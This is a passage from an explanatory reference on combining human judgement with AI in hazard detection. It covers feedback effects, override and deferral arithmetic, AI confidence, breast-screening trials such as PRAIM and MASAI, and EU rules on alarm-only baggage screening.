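Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

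Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers, for example by pointing out the features that influenced them. The table shows the average effect compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average effect (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
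| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without feedback, AI explanations were associated with clear losses. With feedback, they were associated with gains, but the interval includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

This pattern may arise because an explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and people can only learn which explanations to distrust if they find out which answers were wrong. But the evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the earlier review's other factors included, and the direction of the effect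 did not change. That makes a simple confounder less likely, but an experiment is still needed to show that feedback causes the effect.

If Berger and colleagues are right, the benefit is hard to get in hazard detection because feedback is scarce and lopsided. Someone opens the bags that screeners flag but not the ones they pass, so screeners learn a lot about the machine's false alarms and almost nothing about its misses or their own wrong dismissals. Even if someone pointed out every miss, the screener in the earlier example would see only one every 20 months.

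Airports could supply some of the missing feedback by running the detector on the images they already use for threat image projection and showing screeners its output. Hospitals could use old scans from patients whose diagnosis later became clear. Campagner and colleagues recommend training people with examples of the AI's errors. A short course may not be enough, though, since the screeners in the 2022 baggage experiment practised on 56 images with feedback and still dismissed 42% of the alarms on bombs in trays.

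### When overriding the machine helps

A person who disagrees with the machine can either override it, by keeping their own answer, or switch to the machine's answer. If the person never changes an answer that the machine agrees with, the results follow from simple counting:

advised person's right answers − machine's right answers = right overrides − wrong overrides

advised person's right answers − unaided person's right answers = right switches − wrong switches

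Complementarity occurs if and only if overrides and switches are each right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues proved this condition for fixed rules. If the machine is more accurate than the unaided person, only the overrides need checking, since an advised person who outperforms the machine also outperforms the unaided person.

The counts also help explain why combinations tend to fail when the AI is stronger. The odds that an override is right are the product of two ratios:

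odds = (disagreements the person had right / disagreements the machine had right) × (share of right answers the person kept / share of wrong answers the person kept)

The first ratio is below 1 whenever the machine is more accurate overall. The second measures how well the person chooses when to override the machine, and it equals 1 if the choice is random. Overriding at random therefore does harm whenever the machine is more accurate, and the larger the machine's lead, the more selective the person has to be.

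### Knees, spines and colons

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Advised clinicians did better than unaided clinicians in all seven studies, but better than both unaided clinicians and the AI in only three. The table shows one failure and two successes. The knee study used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers supplied, and the other two used real systems.

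| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | Colorectal video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 288 | 10,580 |
| Clinicians right before advice | 76.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| AI right | 80.2% | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Clinicians right after advice | 77.3% | 88.2% | 80.2% |
| Overrides: right, wrong | 202, 238 | 45, 9 | 954, 251 |
| Switches: right, wrong | 46, 21 | 38, 5 | 827, 540 |
| Agreed answers changed: to right, to wrong | 1, 11 | 10, 16 | 245, 173 |

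By overriding the AI on the knee scans, the radiologists lost 36 more right answers than they gained. They lost another 10 by changing answers that the AI had agreed with, so they finished 46 right answers below the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept 91% of their right answers but also 84% of their wrong ones, so the second ratio in the formula was 1.08, below the 1.27 they needed to break even.

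The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays chose much better. They kept 90% of their right answers and only 19% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 4.7, and finished 9 percentage points above the better party. They did so even though, when they changed answers on which they and the machine had agreed, they made them worse more often than better. Campagner and colleagues extend their condition to such cases by requiring that the net gain from overrides and the net gain from switches each exceed the net loss from changing agreed answers. Here the gains were 36 and 33, and the loss was 6.

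It isn't clear why the orthopaedists were so selective. The original study was about activation maps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image influenced the AI, so the orthopaedists may have seen more than just the AI's answer. The study also used only 12 X-rays, and the result could have been different with another 12.

The colorectal figures come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips. They kept 64% of their right answers and 23% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. They gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 540 times, which is automation bias, but switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 827 times. With the AI, they did 3.4 percentage points better than alone. Complementarity is therefore possible even when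 people often follow the machine's mistakes.

In all four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in these studies kept their own answer in 68–87% of disagreements. They intervened often, but not selectively enough to improve on an AI that was usually right. This explanation fits the counts better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suggest, in which a strong AI discourages people from intervening.

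In all seven studies, clinicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Doing so may also make people more attached to their first answer, which would be a disadvantage when the AI is better than they are.

### How far the errors overlapped

The same counts show that the clinicians' errors were more strongly correlated with the AI's in the colorectal study (0.36) than in the knee study (0.04), where they were nearly independent. When the simulated knee AI was wrong, the radiologists were right 73% of the time, close to their usual 76%. When the real colorectal AI was wrong, the endoscopists were right only 52% of the time, compared with their usual 77%.

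A simulated AI can make human help look more valuable than it would be with a real AI. Researchers choose which cases the simulated AI gets wrong, and unless they deliberately choose cases that are also hard for people, its errors will overlap very little with human errors. A real AI often has trouble with the same blurred or unusual images as a doctor.

The other studies show that this is not a firm rule. The error correlation was 0.01 in the spinal X-ray study, which used a real AI, and 0.35 in a study of heart traces, which used a simulated one.

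Lower overlap between a person's errors and the AI's leaves more room for improvement, but how much of it the person achieves depends on which of the AI's answers they override. At least one of the two was right in 94.6% of the knee cases and 87.0% of the colorectal cases. The radiologists had more to gain but still did worse than the AI, while the endoscopists achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

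A benefit found in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary work. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues report in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (2024) that AI for finding growths during a colonoscopy did well in controlled trials, but that several trials in routine practice, including their own, did not show the same benefit. Finding a growth during a live examination is closer to hazard detection than diagnosing one in a video clip is.

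### Overrides when a miss is worse than a false alarm

Complementarity describes average performance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual definition leaves out the size of the gain and the time, training and effort it requires. They also point out that researchers can only measure complementarity afterwards, on cases where the truth is known, so it doesn't help a person decide what to do about the image on the screen.

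For hazards, the override condition must also account for harm, because one wrong override may be far more harmful than another. Dismissing an alarm can remove a false alarm or lose a hit, while flagging an image that raised no alarm can gain a hit or add a false alarm. The table applies this to the 2022 baggage experiment with electronics in trays, scaled to 10,000 images at a base rate of 4.2%.

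| Override | Right | Wrong | Share right | Worthwhile if a miss is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an alarm | 750 | 132 | 85% | less than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Flagging an image without an alarm | 42 | 785 | 5% | more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm |

If a missed bomb is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary search, the screeners' dismissals did more harm than good, because the 132 bombs they dismissed outweigh the 750 searches they avoided. Their extra flags did more good than harm, because the 42 bombs they added outweigh the 785 extra searches. Accuracy alone gives the opposite result, with the dismissals looking excellent and the extra flags terrible. Some of the extra flags came from screeners who thought they had seen a gun or knife, so the second row makes them look slightly worse than they were.

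This supports the policy of letting screeners add alarms but not dismiss them. A school with gun-detecting cameras needs to put more emphasis on letting staff dismiss alarms, because a false alarm there can bring armed police. In both places, the operator should count added and dismissed alarms separately, because false alarms would dominate a single figure for how often staff are right to disagree with the machine.

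### Why people override good systems

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, suggests three reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving the machine's answer every time feels like doing nothing. They underestimate how accurate the machine is, even after seeing the statistics. They also tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from a person.

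Another, simpler reason the article gives is that most systems provide little indication of when they are wrong. A radiologist who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular scan is among the other 20%. Some harmful overrides are therefore reasonable attempts to catch errors with too little information.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that people underestimate good systems. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people tried to detect signals with and without an automated aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, and compared people's results with the best possible use of the aid. People always fell short of that standard, most of all when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough as it became more useful.

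Signal detection theory shows how this can turn a helpful person into a harmful one. Suppose someone always gives the machine's evidence the same weight as their own. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the combined discriminability is:

d′ = (d_H + d_M) / √2

Here d_H is the person's discriminability and d_M the machine's. The combination outperforms the machine alone only if d_M is less than about 2.4 times d_H. The person with a d′ of 1.5 in the earlier example improved on a machine with a d′ of 2.0, but would reduce a machine's d′ of 4.0 to about 3.9. If the person's and machine's evidence has a correlation of 0.4, adding the person lowers performance once the machine's d′ exceeds about 1.5 times their own.

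Updating the machine can therefore make a previously useful habit harmful. People may need to be told, and to see for themselves, that the new version's advice deserves more weight.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

People could better choose which of the machine's answers to override if its stated confidence were higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that this property is essential to good joint decisions. It is different from calibration. An AI that is right on 80% of images and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to override.

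Lee and colleagues rely mainly on research with pairs of people. In one set of experiments, two people looked for a faint pattern and discussed how sure they were. Pairs of similar ability did better together than either member alone, but when one member was much better, combining their judgements made the result worse. Lee and colleagues recommend that an AI report its confidence in each answer, its long-run accuracy, and how well its confidence has separated right answers from wrong ones, but they do not test these recommendations.

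*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) reports a direct test in which 110 people watched short animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. Each person answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. Before seeing the AI's answer, they were right 55% of the time on average.

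The researchers gave different people different AIs. They measured how informative the confidence was by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means the confidence was uninformative. The table also shows the best possible result, which they calculated from their formula for an ideal decision-maker whose own answers are right 55% of the time.

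| AI accuracy | Chance that a right answer had higher confidence | Best possible result | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 77% | 78% |

People advised by the 66%-accurate AI with the most informative confidence did 12 percentage points better than that AI alone. People advised by the 55%-accurate AI did just as well, and better than people whose AI was more accurate but had less informative confidence. An employer who picks a system on accuracy alone could therefore choose the worse adviser. Two of the results slightly exceed the calculated limit, which assumes that people are equally unsure about every animation, whereas their own confidence carried some information.

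If a machine's confidence separated its right and wrong answers perfectly, the person could accept every right answer and use their own judgement for the rest. With m for the machine's accuracy and p for the person's accuracy on the cases the machine gets wrong, the result would be:

best possible accuracy = m + (1 − m)p

For the 66% AI this gives 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55, or about 85%. It is fair to use the person's overall accuracy for p with a simulated AI whose errors are independent of the person's. For the real colorectal AI, the endoscopists' overall accuracy of 77% would give a limit of 94%, but they were right on only 52% of the cases the AI got wrong, so the true limit was 87%. Accurate confidence scores from a machine are less useful if people are unsure about the same images.

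Participants in the experiment also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy. The experiment can't show how well people would use the AI's confidence without that feedback. The 2024 review found no significant effect from displaying confidence, possibly because most of the experiments it covered gave no feedback or because the confidence was not very informative.

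People's confidence may also be a weak guide to whether they are right. A measure called meta-d′ expresses, on the d′ scale, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports that it averaged only 0.09 for people who received human guidance and 0.13 for those who received AI guidance. People who can barely tell when they are right will struggle to judge when to override the machine, however informative it is.

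In-Mind suggests showing confidence in broad categories such as low, medium and high, because people find percentages hard to use. For the explosives detector, this could mean splitting its alarms into strong and weak ones. Suppose the detector's scores for images with and without explosives follow two equally wide bell curves, and only 1% of harmless images score high enough to trigger a strong alarm. At a base rate of 4.2%, 62% of strong alarms would be real, compared with 17% of weak ones and 27% of all alarms.

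However, about half of the bombs the detector marked would get only a weak alarm, and screeners might dismiss those more readily than before. Alarms would also be much less likely to be real when hazards are rarer. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one strong alarm in 265 would be real, so an airport would still need a rule for what screeners must do with each type.

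## Dividing the images between machine and human

A person who receives a machine's advice still has to look at every image. Under deferral, the machine classifies some images by itself and passes the rest to a person, which saves labour where radiologists are scarce or queues are long. However, nobody looks at the images the machine clears, so any hazard in them is missed.

### Choosing who decides each image

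Under a deferral rule, the machine first scores the image. The rule then estimates whether the machine or the person is more likely to classify it correctly, and the system assigns the image to that one.

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The machine classifies the images for which its confidence is above the threshold and passes the rest to a person. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, online workers labelled the images for which a network's confidence was low. This rule uses no information about the person, so it may pass on images that people are even more likely to misclassify than the machine is.

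For hazards, the rule should also take account of how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a calibrated machine gives an image a chance q of showing a hazard, and the person has a hit rate of h and a false alarm rate of f. If the machine would otherwise clear the image, it should pass it to the person when:

q × h × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × f × cost of a false alarm + cost of looking

The left side is the harm the person would prevent by catching a hazard. The right side is the harm from the person's false alarms plus the cost of their time. If the machine would otherwise flag the image, it should pass it on when:

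(1 − q) × (1 − f) × cost of a false alarm > q × (1 − h) × cost of a miss + cost of looking

In this case the person helps by dismissing false alarms and does harm by dismissing real hazards.

The person in earlier examples has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and having the person look at an image is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the machine should clear images with less than a 0.37% chance of a hazard, flag those above 7.8%, and pass the rest to the person. Each image the person sees is therefore probably harmless.

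This calculation assumes that the person is equally likely to catch every hazard. But hazards that the machine scores low may also be hard for a person to see, and this matters a great deal when the machine clears images by itself.

### Training a classifier to defer

The best-known methods for learning a deferral rule date from 2018 to 2023. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits *Predict Responsibly* (2018), by Madras and colleagues, with introducing the problem of learning to defer. Their method includes human errors in the loss that training tries to reduce. The loss is the machine's error if it keeps an image, and the person's error plus a penalty for their time if it passes the image on. The classifier can then concentrate on images that people get wrong, since it will pass many of the others to a person.

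This cost is hard to reduce directly. Training works by small adjustments, but the decision to defer is a yes or no that changes all at once. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "defer" as an extra category alongside "hazard" and "harmless". For each training image, the substitute cost is:

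cost = −log(share of the correct category) − r × log(share of "defer")

Here r is 1 if the person labelled that image correctly and 0 if not. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the three shares become proportional to the chance of a hazard, the chance of no hazard and the chance that the person is right. If these chances are 70%, 30% and 80%, the shares are 39%, 17% and 44%. The third share is the largest, so the system defers to the person. It keeps the image when its best answer is more likely to be right than the person's.

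That version counts all errors equally, which works poorly for rare hazards. If an image has a 1% chance of showing a hazard, the machine's answer of "harmless" is right 99% of the time, while the person in the example would be right about 95% of the time, so the system would keep the image and clear it. Under the costs used above, it should pass the image to the person, so a developer has to build those costs into the training.

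CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, adds a rule for when to defer to a clinician to an existing classifier without retraining it, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product that it cannot alter. It uses past cases that record the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis to learn at which scores the clinician did better. But images with low scores contain very few hazards to learn from. If only three in 10,000 show a cancer, records of 100,000 such images would include about 30 cancers from which to estimate the clinicians' hit rate.

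Later research has examined the people who receive the images. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose performance changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts who can handle only a limited number of cases. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) covers groups of experts with few example answers available. All three problems arise in hazard detection. For example, a rule based on how screeners perform when rested could send them too many images when they are tired.

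Tests of these methods often differ greatly from working conditions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used small everyday pictures with added noise, and altered real human labels to create three experts with different strengths. One, for example, was reliable on frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The method learned to send pictures to the more suitable experts, but staff at airports and hospitals rarely differ so clearly, and those workplaces rarely have as many examples of each category.

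### How many hazards are lost when nobody looks

In a hypothetical screening programme, 600 of 100,000 scans show cancer. The machine clears the 60,000 scans with the lowest scores, 18 of which show cancer. If readers would have caught 40% of those 18, the programme misses about seven more cancers and saves 60,000 readings. Readers would have missed the other 11 anyway.

The readers' average hit rate is the wrong figure to use here because it can overstate or understate the loss. If they find 80% of all the cancers in the programme, applying that rate to the 18 cancers in the cleared scans would suggest a loss of 14, twice the true number. But if the machine gave low scores to a kind of tumour that was obvious to readers but absent from its training data, readers might have caught all 18.

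| Readers' hit rate on the cleared cancers | Cancers lost | Readings saved per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 33,000 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 8,300 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 4,200 |
| 100% | 18 | 3,300 |

The more human and machine errors overlap, the less is gained by merging their judgements and the less is lost by letting the machine clear images that no person reads. If people catch most of the hazards the machine misses, they are valuable as a second check under the either rule, which flags an image when either the person or the machine does. Those same hazards are missed if the machine clears the images alone.

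Clearing scans also makes cancer more common among the scans left for the readers. Those 40,000 scans contain 582 cancers, so the base rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.5%. People miss a smaller share of hazards when hazards are more common, so the readers may improve. If readers who saw every scan would have found 80% of all 600 cancers, including 40% of the 18 that the machine cleared, they would have found 81.2% of the other 582. Raising that to 82.5% would make up for the seven or so cancers they would have found among the cleared scans. If they would also have flagged 2% of the harmless scans that the machine cleared, about 1,200 healthy people would avoid a false alarm and further tests.

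At 30 seconds a reading, the programme saves about 69 hours of readers' time for each additional cancer missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hospitals use those hours. A hospital with a long backlog might use them to diagnose other patients sooner, while one that cut staff would only save money.

### Mammograms tagged as normal in Germany

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an early test of this approach. Dembrower and colleagues (2020) used software to score past mammograms from Sweden, from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. They concluded that software could clear many mammograms without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found, potentially halving the radiologists' work. They also proposed further imaging for women whose mammograms scored highly even though two radiologists had cleared them.

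PRAIM, the German breast screening study cited at the start of this reference, also used software with two thresholds. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 57% of the total, as normal. It had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these mammograms clear, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

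Two radiologists still read every mammogram, including those tagged as normal, so the study gives a real counterpart to the invented example. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, or 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers in the study. Leaving the tagged mammograms unread would have meant missing one cancer for every 5,800 women whose mammograms were tagged. It would also have avoided 3,022 recalls of women without cancer, or 67 for each cancer missed. Any other cancers in these mammograms don't affect the comparison, because the radiologists missed them too.

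The true loss could be higher than 45 cancers if the tag made radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. Those using the viewer typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one without a tag or safety-net alert. The difference in cancers found may also reflect which mammograms radiologists chose to read in the viewer, and the counts are small, at 20 and 25 cancers.

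Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms in the AI group. The group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected and 15% fewer recalls than the group without AI. The number of mammograms to read would have fallen by 56.7%. Reading time would have fallen by less, about 46%, because tagged mammograms in the AI group took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 seconds for the others.

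In practice, radiologists still read everything, and use of the software was associated with a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. The safety net accounts for a good part of the increase in detection. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another radiologist might have flagged some of these without the alert.

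The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. They could see the tags in their worklist, and some read the tagged mammograms with AI, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before correction, the AI group had only 8% more cancers detected per 1,000 women and 16% more recalls. The researchers corrected for the choice of viewer by giving the most weight to cases where the same pair of radiologists might equally well have used either one. They checked the method in several ways, including a test with a placebo in place of the AI, which found almost no difference, as expected if the method works. But the claim that recalls did not rise depends on the correction, and an observational study cannot rule out that the groups differed in some other way.

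### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided that problem by randomly assigning women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. It assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lehnen and colleagues, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

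About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes. Removing one of two readings from 90% of cases saves 45% of all readings, close to the 44.2% reduction in the trial.

The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

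These results could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

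Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that using AI did not lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just inside that limit. The result does not rule out an increase of 10%, although a decrease is more likely.

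The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. Seventy-five were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the differences.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 105,915 | 461,818 |
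| Who received AI support | Assigned at random | Depended on radiologists' choices |
| Radiologists per mammogram with AI | One for about 90%, two for the rest | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Reduction in readings | 44% | 57% if nobody read tagged mammograms |
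| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not in the 2025 results |

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can use one radiologist instead of two for most mammograms if that radiologist has AI support. It does not show which part of the arrangement helped. The marks may have drawn attention to tumours that radiologists would have overlooked, and the risk scores may have made them search high-risk mammograms more carefully. An airport or hospital that copied the division of work without the marks could get a worse result.

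In both studies, the software never cleared a mammogram without a radiologist looking at it. The evidence for leaving mammograms unread therefore comes from calculations like those in PRAIM, which assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they do now.

### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed a woman, and finding one leads to surgery or other treatment she did not need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. They cannot tell which women it affects, so researchers look for it by comparing groups.

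The MASAI figures are consistent with a good deal of it. The trial's rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was still higher, at 420 compared with 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, and a gap of 65 or more would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

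Some of the other 65 are probably cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening round or later, and finding them early may help the women. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis. The two-year follow-up cannot distinguish these two groups, but later screening rounds could. If AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening.

Overdiagnosis would also make the software look better at finding dangerous cancers than it is. The trial's hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, counting interval cancers as misses. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless and were left out of the calculation, the hit rate with AI would be about 77%, which would cut its advantage by about half.

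In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes a more favourable view, arguing that most of MASAI's extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Invasive cancers can spread, so they are less likely to be harmless than abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, known as ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). The increase in the trial's hit rate also came from invasive cancers, not DCIS. But some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, so the type of tumour alone does not show whether finding the extra cancers was a benefit.

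The concern is greater for PRAIM. With AI support, DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 cases per 1,000 women (67.6%), while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS. Among the invasive cancers, AI support was associated with 30% more of the least aggressive grade and 29% fewer of the most aggressive, but both differences only just exceed what chance might produce, and the researchers compared many subgroups. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis and planned two to three years of follow-up to see whether interval cancers fell.

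Overdiagnosis is mostly a problem in medical screening, because a gun in a bag is a hazard no matter when someone would have used it. But a similar problem can arise wherever an operator counts detections as successes. If new software at an airport mainly finds more nail scissors, the number of prohibited items found will rise with little improvement in safety.

### Other breast screening studies

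Other trials had broadly favourable results, but most tested different arrangements. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD (described in the section on fixed rules), software replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly.

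Combining these two studies with MASAI gives 13% more cancers detected, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this figure because the studies tested different uses of AI. One replaced a radiologist with AI, another used AI to advise a radiologist, and MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. An average of the three does not describe any arrangement that a hospital could adopt.

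Programmes have also reported improvements after adopting AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, the false alarm rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. Comparisons over time are less reliable than a randomised trial, since staff, equipment or the women attending may also have changed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of AI in Hungary as an extra reader after two radiologists. This arrangement can find more cancers but does not reduce the number of readings.

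A threshold chosen on past images may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which researchers first tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms. The software's hit rate was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both rates are low partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram. They then ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect the women's care. Its scores had shifted, so they had to reset the threshold.

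Such a shift is particularly dangerous when software clears images by itself. If a new scanner lowers every score slightly, the software will clear more images, and nobody will see the hazards among them. An operator can get an early warning by tracking the share of images the software clears. In PRAIM, the developers had set the threshold to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal, and the actual share was 56.7%. A sudden rise to 70% would be a reason to stop letting the software clear images until someone had found the cause. But the software could also start missing one kind of tumour without visibly changing the overall share.

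### Alarm-only viewing at airports

Airports already divide images this way for bags that travel in an aircraft's hold. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), a machine first searches each bag for explosives, and screeners inspect only the bags that trigger an alarm. Passengers cannot reach these bags during the flight, so guns and knives in them are not an immediate threat, and screeners look only for working bombs.

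Cabin baggage is harder because the system must also find guns, knives and other items that passengers could use on board. Under alarm-only viewing, the newer weapons-detection software described earlier checks every bag, and screeners see only those it flags. European law has allowed alarm-only viewing since April 2023. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. For scanners that also detect explosives automatically, either a screener must view the image or approved software must analyse it.

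The regulation treats weapon and explosives alarms differently. If the software flags a possible knife, a screener must be satisfied that the bag contains nothing prohibited. An explosives alarm normally requires a further search by another method, such as a hand search. However, if an airport installed its explosives detector before July 2023 and uses it without the new software, a screener may clear an alarm after identifying the object. Screeners can therefore still dismiss most weapon alarms, with the risks described in the section on how people respond to alarms, but they can no longer catch what the software misses.

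As in breast screening, the harm from that loss depends on how many of the software's misses people would have caught. Suppose software with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% examines ten million bags, of which 1,000 contain a weapon. If screeners viewed only the bags that set off an alarm, they would see about 500,000 images instead of ten million, but the software would clear 100 bags containing weapons. In the experiments by Huegli and colleagues, screeners found from 18% to at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed, depending on how well the bombs were hidden. If those rates also applied to weapons, screeners would have found from 18 to at least 60 of the 100 weapons by viewing every bag.

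Screeners might recover some of this loss by searching better, because weapons would appear in about one in 560 of the images they saw, instead of one in 10,000, and they would have more time for each image. But this would help only with weapons the software had flagged, not with those it had not learned to recognise.

Checking a sample of cleared bags would reveal little about these misses. If the airport in this example showed screeners a random 1% of the cleared images, they would look at 95,000 images, of which on average only one would contain a weapon. The airport would learn more from covert tests and stored images of weapons, provided it used them on the software as well as the screeners.

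### What the 2026 certification covers

Smiths Detection (2026) described the April result mentioned earlier as "certification" by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). The company says the software delivers "true alarm-only viewing" and lets staff "bypass routine image review". It also cites earlier approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

ECAC describes its own role more narrowly in its *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, which states that the evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification of the equipment by ECAC". ECAC coordinates laboratory tests and lists the products that meet a European performance standard. Smiths Detection's use of "certification" is understandable, because a good result makes a product automatically eligible for approval under European Union rules, but national authorities still decide whether airports may use it.

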